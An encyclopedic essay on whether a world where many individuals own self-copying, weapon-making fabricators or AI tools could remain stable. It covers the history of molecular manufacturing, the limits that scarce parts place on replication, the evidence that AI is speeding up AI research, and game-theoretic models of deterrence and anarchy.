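# Whether a stable equilibrium can exist when many individuals can build weapons that build further weapons

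## The question and where it came from

Weapons have mostly been separate from the machinery that makes them. Rifles, for example, come from factories that need steel, machine tools and trained workers, so a government that wants fewer rifles can watch the factories. A general-purpose fabricator would end that separation. It is a machine or system that can make a wide range of products from a design, including weapons and parts of other fabricators. Its owner could make rifles, then a second fabricator, then, given a better design, an improved one.

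The question is whether a world in which very many people own weapons that can build further weapons could settle into a stable equilibrium. This is a state that no actor gains by leaving and that the world returns to after a small disturbance. Two nuclear-armed states may deter each other for decades, but it is much less clear what would deter a million strangers who each own an arms factory that can grow. Some writers conclude that such a world could not stay at peace, while others expect governments, defences and physical limits to keep it in check.

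### Terms

No individual owns a complete general-purpose fabricator. An industrial economy comes close, since it makes its own machine tools, but it takes millions of people to run. The purest imagined case is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products by positioning molecules with precise mechanical control. The machine that would do this is called a nanofactory, and Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with the proposal, pictures one that could fit on a desktop. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes a machine that would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen and follow a data file, as a 3D printer does.

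An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It produces text, code and designs rather than physical objects. It is relevant here because the scarcity of skill has helped limit how many people can make dangerous things, and a model can put some of that skill into a file that is almost free to copy.

"Many individuals" means thousands or millions of private people and small groups, too many for any government to know them all. This differs in kind from a world of a few armed states, because a state has territory, a population to lose and a known location for retaliation, while an anonymous attacker may have none of these. Some of the best-known writing on self-copying production is about states, and applying its conclusions to individuals requires further argument.

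### From assemblers to AI

The idea goes back to Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "replicating assemblers", molecular machines that would build things, including more machines like themselves. Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything, but he conceded that they could "expand their own toolkits by assembling new tools". Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote this line in their 2004 survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It already contains most of the later problem, because a tool that makes better tools has no obvious final product.

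Readers remembered a different passage, which warned of replicators loose in the open, tough and small enough to spread faster than anyone could stop them, at least if nobody had prepared. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted it at length, and the scenario became known as "grey goo". It has not turned out to be the central worry. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, Drexler came to hold that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In a later preface to the book, Drexler blamed a public misreading of it for making the subject taboo in the United States for a decade. Drexler also told GiveWell that grey goo could not happen by accident and would take deliberate design. A desktop nanofactory cannot spread on its own, but it could make another nanofactory at its owner's request, so attention moved from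 runaway machines to the people who would own them.

Security writers considered both conflict between states and threats from small groups. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that self-replicating production, or military production fully automated by AI, would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal states. In 1995, Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had worried about "five smart guys" from a poor country who see a chance to turn the world upside down. Petersen and Egan repeated his remark in *Small Security* (US National Defense University, March 2002) and compared the problem with terrorism, which also involves stateless actors, loose organisation, low cost and widely available weapons.

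Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave the small-actor version its best-known form. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, and Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would amplify the destruction, because one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also noted that companies were developing these technologies for profit, with no clear line between commercial and military use, which makes them harder to restrict than the nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos.

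In the essay, Joy called the breakthrough to assemblers quite likely within twenty years, but 2020 passed without one. Joy doubted that defensive shields would work and proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. The precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. On Joy's account, American officials saw that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create and that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Both sides of the present dispute can use this example, because it supports the claim that such weapons spread and also shows that a government recognized this and acted on it.

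The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organisation that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix led in the 2000s, tried to turn the worry into engineering and policy work. Its April 2003 report identified eleven risks, including, according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), an unstable arms race between two nations and weapons that were small, cheap and very numerous. Phoenix also published an 84-page design for a personal-size nanofactory. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder announced that it could make a wide array of products, including more nanofactories. He expected each tabletop machine to be able to make ten thousand more before long. He told readers of the Foresight Institute that the people using the factories might run amok, though the factories themselves could not.

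Phoenix said, though, that existing engineering could supply every part of the design except the fabricator mechanism, which has to place the molecules. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix thought that some international regulation might prove necessary, but they also listed worldwide oppressive governance among the dangers, along with a fast arms race and global war.

An early statement of the optimistic view comes from an October 2013 conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2014) summarised and put online. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people become serious and cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous. He proposed looking for historical cases to test this, though nobody in the conversation worked through one in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, was far more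 doubtful. In MIRI's transcript, he grants that the government knows biotechnology is dangerous, though not how dangerous or which parts of it, and says that the government cannot understand nanotechnology. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, disagreed about biology and recalled that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had declined to fund synthetic biology for a time because of safety concerns.

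In January 2026, Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that extends the old argument to biology and AI. Its section on misuse is headed "A surprising and terrible empowerment", which the blogger madplay, in *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, reads as an echo of Joy. In passages reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says biology worries him most by far, because attacks could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against. He is concerned that AI might give disturbed, unskilled people the ability to carry out such attacks, which they have so far lacked. He thinks attacks probably won't start the instant they become widely possible, but he worries that the risk adds up across millions of people and a few years.

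The thing that copies itself changed between 1986 and 2026. In Drexler's and Treder's versions it was the production machinery. With a biological weapon it is the pathogen, which multiplies in the people it infects, so its maker may need very little production capacity. With an open-weight model the thing copied is a file. An inspector might find a factory or notice an unusual order for materials, but has little hope of finding every copy of a file. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since described the general worry as the vulnerable world hypothesis, under which some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed quite differently.

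### Where molecular manufacturing stands

Molecular manufacturing is still a proposal, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanofactory. The fullest neutral survey of expert opinion is GiveWell's from June 2015, which GiveWell calls a shallow overview. It found no scientific consensus on whether the technology is possible even in principle.

By then, two scientific academies had assessed the idea. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide, because nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would reach. It recommended funding experiments. The Royal Society was dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell gave that verdict limited weight because the relevant pages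 of the report cited very little and seemed to address Drexler's older idea of free-moving assemblers more than factories.

If the machines worked as Drexler calculated in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), a production system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. No experiment has confirmed that figure. Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a version able to pose serious risks might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other scientists GiveWell spoke to expected it later. The decade has now passed, but that is little evidence about the physics, because the forecast depended on a condition that was not in place when Drexler and Phoenix made it. GiveWell had found no focused research effort under way in 2015.

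More important for the question of control, the people GiveWell interviewed for the survey also thought that a close observer of the field would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capability, unless someone ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If they are right, governments would have some warning, though they might not use it.

### The two arguments

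The case for instability runs as follows.

1. The tools spread. Machines, designs or model files reach many private holders, and nobody can take them back.
2. The tools compound. Holders use them to make more tools and better ones, so a small start becomes a large capacity.
3. Attack outpaces defence. Doing great harm costs less, or takes less time, than preventing it.
4. Some holders will attack, or will fear attack so much that they strike first.
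5. No authority can stop them in time.

Therefore no peaceful arrangement among the holders lasts.

The case for containment starts from different facts.

1. The tools depend on scarce inputs, such as special materials, precise components, energy or practical know-how, which an authority can watch or withhold.
2. Governments hold more of the tools, and better ones, than any private person does.
3. Defences use the same technology, so whatever makes attack cheaper makes detection, protection and repair cheaper too.
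4. People notice dangerous uses and restrict them.

Therefore attacks may still happen, but they stay small or rare enough for order to recover.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. If every new fabricator needs a component that only a few firms can make, the tools can spread but not compound. Many people then have a dangerous machine, but no one can turn one machine into ten thousand, and the problem resembles ordinary arms control. If the tools compound very quickly but defence gains as much from this as attack does, the growth strengthens whoever starts with the most, which would normally be a government. Biology is a different case, because the weapon compounds even though the attacker's equipment may not.

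The argument for instability, as stated, needs all five of its premises. A reader who gives each an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33 percent. The premises are not really independent, since tools that compound faster also leave any authority less time to act, and this raises the combined chance. Containment looks easier to defend because one strong barrier might be enough. Scarce inputs, for example, could limit weapon-building even if officials were slow to notice it. But a barrier has to hold against every holder, year after year, and a government with far better tools than its citizens may still act too late to prevent the damage.

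The two sides also disagree less than the lists suggest. Joy denied that the new technologies would need rare materials, which directly contradicts the first containment premise, yet he still hoped that people would notice the danger and hold back. Amodei expects some individuals to attempt terrible things, but according to MIRI's summary, in 2013 he also thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety. Both positions are consistent. This question differs from older ones about guns and explosives because of the claim that these weapons can build further weapons. Engineers can measure how far a machine can go in making its own parts.

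## How far tools can copy and improve themselves

Making weapons, copying the tool that makes them, and improving that tool are three abilities that often occur separately, though arguments about weapons that build weapons tend to treat them as one. A gunsmith's workshop makes weapons but does not make other workshops. A machine could keep copying itself without ever improving. A lathe can help a machinist make a more accurate lathe, but no lathe has ever built one alone. An owner who can make weapons and copy the tool can turn a small arsenal into a large one. If that owner can also improve the tool, rivals cannot predict what weapons they will face next year.

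### Von Neumann's machine and closure

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. A machine that builds from instructions would need instructions describing everything in it, including the instructions themselves, which leads to an infinite regress. Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions twice. One part of the machine, the constructor, reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. Another part, the copier, duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the two in order and places the duplicate inside the new machine. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds a second machine that has its own copy of the description and can therefore copy itself too.

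Von Neumann then added a product D to the description, so that each new machine came with a D. If D is a weapon, one set of instructions covers both weapon-making and copying. Any change to the instructions passes to every later copy, including a change that improves D. But the scheme has no way of finding improvements. Most random changes to a working design spoil it, and someone has to work out which ones help.

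Von Neumann also gave his machine easy surroundings. In one version it floated among ready-made parts and only had to pick out the right ones. A real machine has to make its parts or get them from elsewhere. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of its parts and inputs that a production system can make itself.

A 1980 NASA summer study, in which Freitas took part, examined a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. His later survey with Merkle discusses the study's analysis of closure. A system has matter closure if it can make all its parts from the raw material around it, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it has all the instructions and control it needs to run without people. The NASA group thought the factory might make more than 90 percent of its own mass. The rest would be shipped from Earth as what the group called vitamin parts, such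 as computer chips and precision bearings, which are light but very hard to make.

### When doubling stops

With complete closure and unlimited raw material, the number of machines follows a simple formula:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the starting number, t is the elapsed time and T is the doubling time. Drexler's unconfirmed figure for T in molecular manufacturing is less than 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one machine would multiply to more than Treder's ten thousand after fourteen doublings, in under 39 hours.

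Suppose that each new machine needs one chip that the owner has to buy, and that suppliers sell 1,000 chips a month. The owner starts with one machine, and the stock doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 machines, as the formula predicts. In the eleventh month they could build another 1,024, but only 1,000 chips are for sale. From then on the stock grows by 1,000 a month. After twenty months the formula gives about 1,050,000 machines, but the owner has about 11,000, unless the owner hoarded chips in the early months. Machines that worked a hundred times faster would reach the limit sooner, but their number would still grow by only 1,000 a month after that.

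Better closure raises the limit but does not remove it. If a redesign lets one chip serve two machines, the stock of machines grows by 2,000 a month, still linearly. If chip sales are growing, the stock eventually grows at the same rate as chip sales, however short T is.

The owners also have to share those 1,000 chips a month. If a million people each want one more machine, supplying them all takes 1,000 months, or about 83 years. A scarce part therefore limits many small owners much more than one rich buyer who can outbid them.

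Energy and feedstock, the raw material that a machine works on, set limits of the same kind. An owner with ten kilowatts of power can run only ten one-kilowatt machines at once. A printer that uses plastic stops when the plastic runs out. The owner can use some machines to make solar panels or recycle scrap, but those machines could otherwise have been making more machines, so this lengthens T.

Robot makers can build only as many robots as their supply of bought parts allows. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They think this pace is probably anomalous, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Each humanoid in their reference design needs six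 planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. At the current pace, robot makers would reach that limit after five doublings, or two and a half years.

But that ceiling can rise. Unlike chips, reducers can be made without clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could plausibly raise output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. So a scarce part may limit growth for decades or for only a few years, depending on how hard it is for others to make.

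Improving a tool runs into another obstacle, because a new design needs testing and debugging. If a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, the whole job goes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose design takes three quarters of the time needed to develop a new machine and testing takes one quarter. Making design a hundred times faster would make the whole job only 3.9 times faster, and even instant design would make it only 4 times faster. More machines let an engineer run more tests at once, but they do not shorten a test of whether a bearing lasts a year. Skipping that test is risky in a self-copying system because a hidden fault would be copied into every later machine.

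### Printers, lathes and robot plants

The best-known attempt to build a self-copying machine for private owners is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one. Not counting fasteners, the early models could print roughly half of their own parts by number. People still had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and heated nozzle, and assemble the printer by hand. The printed parts were mostly brackets and mounts, which were the easiest parts to get elsewhere.

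RepRap spread, and its users improved it by changing the designs and publishing their changes. Some started companies. Prusa Research, a Czech firm that grew out of the project, has used hundreds of its own printers to print parts for new ones. Other manufacturers went back to moulded plastic, because a mould turns out a bracket in seconds while a printer may need an hour. A machine that can make almost anything is usually slow at making any particular thing, so firms have little commercial reason to pursue machines that make all their own parts as an end in itself. A person who wanted to avoid suppliers and inspectors would have a better reason, but would have to accept slower production.

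Machine tools are much older and come closer to making all of their own metal parts. Lathes and milling machines make most of the precise metal parts in other lathes and milling machines. Tools can also be used to make better tools without copying themselves. Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay used screw-cutting lathes to make more accurate screws, which he then used in more accurate lathes. Skilled amateurs can still build a small metal workshop largely from scrap, but it takes them months, and the finished machines don't contain the skill needed to build more.

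In the most automated plants, robots already assemble robots. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has run such a factory since 2001, and it can operate for up to a month with nobody on the floor. But the steel, chips and reducers come from other firms outside the factory, and engineers decide what the next model will be. The share of assembly work that robots do there is a poor guide to closure, because most of the work of making a robot happens before its parts reach the assembly line.

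A tool needs much less capability to make weapons than to copy itself. Hobbyists have printed working firearms since 2013. In Ukraine, according to Denain and Rivière, production of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot flies through a video link, began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year. Those workshops could multiply quickly because they bought motors, batteries and chips from a world market that already produced them in huge numbers. They needed very little closure, but they depended on access to that market.

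### How fast an automated economy could double

A whole industrial economy can supply nearly everything its factories need, but it cannot manufacture workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates what would happen if it could. He assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and can therefore also run robots, but no other new technology.

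The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry holds. In a standard version of the method, steady growth has to satisfy

x = Ax + gBx

where x is the output of every industry, A is what each industry uses up per unit of output, B is the equipment it ties up per unit of output, and g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes either replaces what it has used or goes into new capacity. Von Neumann, who had explained how one machine could copy itself, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

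Using the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce.

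Scarce materials have a limited effect on these figures. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost matter little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and a switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Binder also considers what would happen if machines never learned some tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining work. The speed-up formula gives the same twentyfold limit when 5 percent of the work is left to people.

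Growth would start more slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, and robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Denain and Rivière get lower numbers by counting factories and parts. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The two estimates differ in what they cover. Binder's robots include factory arms and self-driving excavators, while Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

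Wartime urgency can speed up production. American fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War surge and by 2.8 a year during it, according to Denain and Rivière. The wartime rate meant doubling about every eight months. The country reached it by converting car factories and sustained it only while the war lasted. Annual doubling is therefore plausible for a single product under government direction, but no economy has come near that rate across all products at once.

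The main weakness in Binder's estimate is its starting assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work. Binder says that current AI is not close to this, and mentions that he has tried to automate his own job without success. The tables show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when or whether anyone will be able to build one.

The system that doubles every year in this calculation is a national economy with 402 industries, each buying from the others. Someone who owns one automated factory has a small piece of that system and still depends on the rest. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect such growth to come first from human workers under AI direction, then from fully autonomous robot factories, and then from nanotechnology. Only nanotechnology would allow a system that makes everything it needs to copy itself to fit on a desk. On physical grounds,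 then, the estimates of fast doubling describe the growth of states and very large firms.

### AI as a tool that builds its successor

Copying an AI model takes only a download. Running the copy takes chips and electricity, so a person with one graphics card can get no more work out of a thousand copies than out of one. In the NASA group's terms, AI brings other machines closer to information closure but has no matter closure of its own.

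AI differs from a lathe or a printer in that AI models now do part of the research that produces better models. Much of the public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to that time.

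METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

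The trend is more certain than the exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

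It is harder to say how well these results carry over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America reports a similar weakness in METR's own tests, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which do not include choosing what to research.

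A more direct approach is to measure how much faster people work with newer tools. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is one small, well-defined task, but it shows a newer tool speeding up the sort of work that goes into building the next one.

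The most important evidence is METR's assessment of a whole company, Anthropic. METR examined internal data and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so that other developers would not see it (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

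AI could double the pace of research once without causing the pace to keep rising. Let r be the number of times AI's research ability doubles each time the total research effort spent so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, AI still helps, but each step takes longer than the last unless people add more researchers or chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warns that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study.

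Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious: he thinks the findings mean full automation of AI research will probably come sooner, but only moderately strengthen the case that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace doubled because of more AI labour, without a matching acceleration in computing power, which is evidence against the view that computing power already tightly limits research. It could still become a tight limit later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

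OpenAI's data on pretraining point the same way but leave the cause open. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, or word fragments, it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

so a model that gives the true next token a higher probability has a lower loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises.

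Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Capability may not have sped up as much, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Two broader capability indexes show no matching acceleration (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

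The drop may also have little to do with AI doing AI research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research along with a backlog of computing power. That would produce the same bend in the line. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the drop might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The Anthropic assessment is better evidence that AI speeds up its own development, because METR examined the research process as well as the results.

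AI research also depends on things that AI does not make, such as chips, power and data centres. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes improving AI software from designing better chips and from producing more chips. New software can be in use within days or weeks, while a new chip plant takes years, so software can improve quickly for a time on existing chips. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, compared with perhaps one to four years for robot technology. Whoever controls the supply of chips may be able to slow this improvement, though probably not immediately.

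### Who has these abilities now

Private people have been able to make some weapons since long before 3D printers existed. They can also copy files without limit, including designs and open-weight models. But no private person can copy the physical tools from raw materials. Someone with a 3D printer, a lathe and an open-weight model still depends on the wider economy for chips, motors and power. Pathogens are an exception because they multiply in their hosts.

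Self-improvement is further along than self-copying, but it is mostly limited to a few companies. They have the chips and data centres, and their internal models are stronger than the ones they release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says loosely that they run their AI with 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Even these companies still need people to direct the research.

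So far, the claim that tools compound holds for large economies and, in part, for the leading AI companies, but not for individuals. But improved tools spread more easily than the means of making them. When a company releases a better model's weights, everyone who downloads them has the better model that day, without owning any of the chips used to train it.

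## What would count as a stable equilibrium

People who all own dangerous tools might still leave one another alone. Game theory has a standard test for whether such an arrangement holds together, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by switching while all the others carry on as before:

u(s*, o*) ≥ u(s, o*) for every alternative s

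Here u is how well a player does, s* is that player's strategy in the equilibrium and o* is what everyone else is doing.

A peace can pass this test and still be fragile. Suppose two neighbours each own a fabricator that can make weapons, and each must choose whether to wait or attack. If both wait, each gets 10. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 9, because attacking uses up resources, and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 5. Both waiting is a Nash equilibrium, because a neighbour who switched to attacking would get 9 instead of 10.

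Suppose one neighbour believes that the other will wait with probability q. Waiting is then worth 10q and attacking is worth 9q + 5(1 − q), so waiting is better only when q is above 5/6. A rumour that raises the feared chance of attack from 10 percent to 20 percent is enough to start a war between two people who both preferred peace. Peace would not return when the rumour ended, because mutual attack is also a Nash equilibrium, and the payoff of anyone who stopped attacking alone would fall from 5 to 0.

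### Crises, arms races and the long run

Nuclear strategists use two narrower tests. Crisis stability means nobody gains by attacking first when tension is high. The two neighbours lack it, because a little fear gives each a first-strike incentive. This is the gain an actor expects from attacking now instead of waiting to be attacked or overtaken. Arms-race stability means nobody gains a lasting advantage by building more weapons, so if one side starts building more, it soon stops or others respond and restore the balance.

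A world in which no one has a reason to strike first or to build more weapons may still not last. Suppose two states have hidden their missiles so well that neither could disarm the other, and each has so many that another hundred would make no difference. If there is still a 1 percent chance each year that a false alarm or a deranged leader starts a war, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 90 percent.

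We cannot easily tell from history which of these two worlds we are in. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still have been 46 percent. If there were very many owners, a few who wanted destruction for its own sake would add to the yearly risk, however sensible everyone else was.

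### Hirshleifer's model of anarchy

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out when a balance among armed rivals corrects itself. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, states competing for the world's resources, and male elephant seals fighting over females. Such rivalries can follow a regular pattern for a long time, so they can be stable without being peaceful.

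In the simplest version, two sides hold resources R1 and R2 out of a fixed total. Side 1 spends a share f1 of its resources on fighting, so its fighting effort is F1 = f1 × R1, and it puts the rest into production. Side 2 does the same with its own share, f2. The fighting then divides the resources again:

R1/R2 = (F1/F2)^m

The number m is the decisiveness of fighting, or how much a side gains from a lead in effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, discuss the same formula as a way to calculate each side's chance of winning a battle with one winner. Luck matters less as m rises, so a side with twice as many weapons wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 89 percent if m is 3.

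Whatever a side captures helps to pay for its next round of fighting, so R1/R2 appears on both sides of the equation. Putting f1R1 and f2R2 in place of F1 and F2 gives

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^m × (R1/R2)^m

and solving for the holdings gives

R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

If the share that side 1 spends on fighting is 10 percent larger than side 2's, the formula gives the point at which their holdings settle.

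| Decisiveness m | Exponent m/(1−m) | Side 1's holdings as a multiple of side 2's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.36 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.12 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 12,500 |

At m = 0.5, a slightly more warlike neighbour ends up slightly richer. At m = 0.99, the same difference leaves the less warlike side with almost nothing, although the balance still technically exists because m is below 1.

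At m = 1 or above, no such balance survives a disturbance. If two sides spend equal shares on fighting and one happens to have 10 percent more resources, each round of fighting raises the ratio of their holdings to the power m. If m is 0.5, the lead falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent after one round and 2.4 percent after two. If m is 1.5, it grows to 15 percent, then 24 percent, and after ten rounds that side has about 240 times as much as the other. Exactly equal holdings would stay equal at m = 1.5, but only until something disturbed them.

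The speed of recovery also depends on m. At m = 0.9, a small lead takes between six and seven rounds to halve, so a second accident could easily happen before the sides have recovered from the first.

Poverty can end an anarchy too. Hirshleifer found that it lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough and incomes stay above the minimum that people need to keep going. The number of contestants affects this. If there are N identical contestants, and income is proportional to the resources each puts into production, each does best by spending the share

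f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

on fighting. At m = 0.5 that is a third of everything when there are two contestants, 47 percent when there are ten, and almost exactly half when there are a million. Income per head is R(1 − m)/(N − m), where R is the total. If R is 1,000 and a person needs 1 to survive, the resources could support 1,000 people at peace. They support 500 in anarchy at m = 0.5 and only 100 at m = 0.9.

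The picture is less bleak if every newcomer brings resources. Income per head then barely changes between ten contestants and a million, so in this model a large number of armed people is not enough to destroy the balance. But the model leaves out much of what makes large numbers frightening. Contestants fight over resources without destroying them, nobody can kill a rival in a surprise attack, and the total never grows. Contestants also choose their efforts to earn as much as they can, so the model excludes anyone who wants to ruin others whatever the loss to themselves.

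Hirshleifer describes two ways for anarchy to end. One is hierarchy, in which somebody wins and rules. The other is "amorphy", in which nobody holds or defends anything for long. He compares amorphy to the open sea, where fish eat what they find and do not guard territories.

### Would fabricators make fighting more decisive?

Later economists found ways for anarchy to survive even when fighting is decisive. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) reviews several of them. In 2001 Grossman, Kim and Mendoza separated the resources people fight over from the time and effort they fight with. A conqueror can take a farmer's land but cannot add the farmer's hours to his own. Captured wealth therefore strengthens him less, so anarchy can last without the strongly diminishing returns to fighting that Hirshleifer required.

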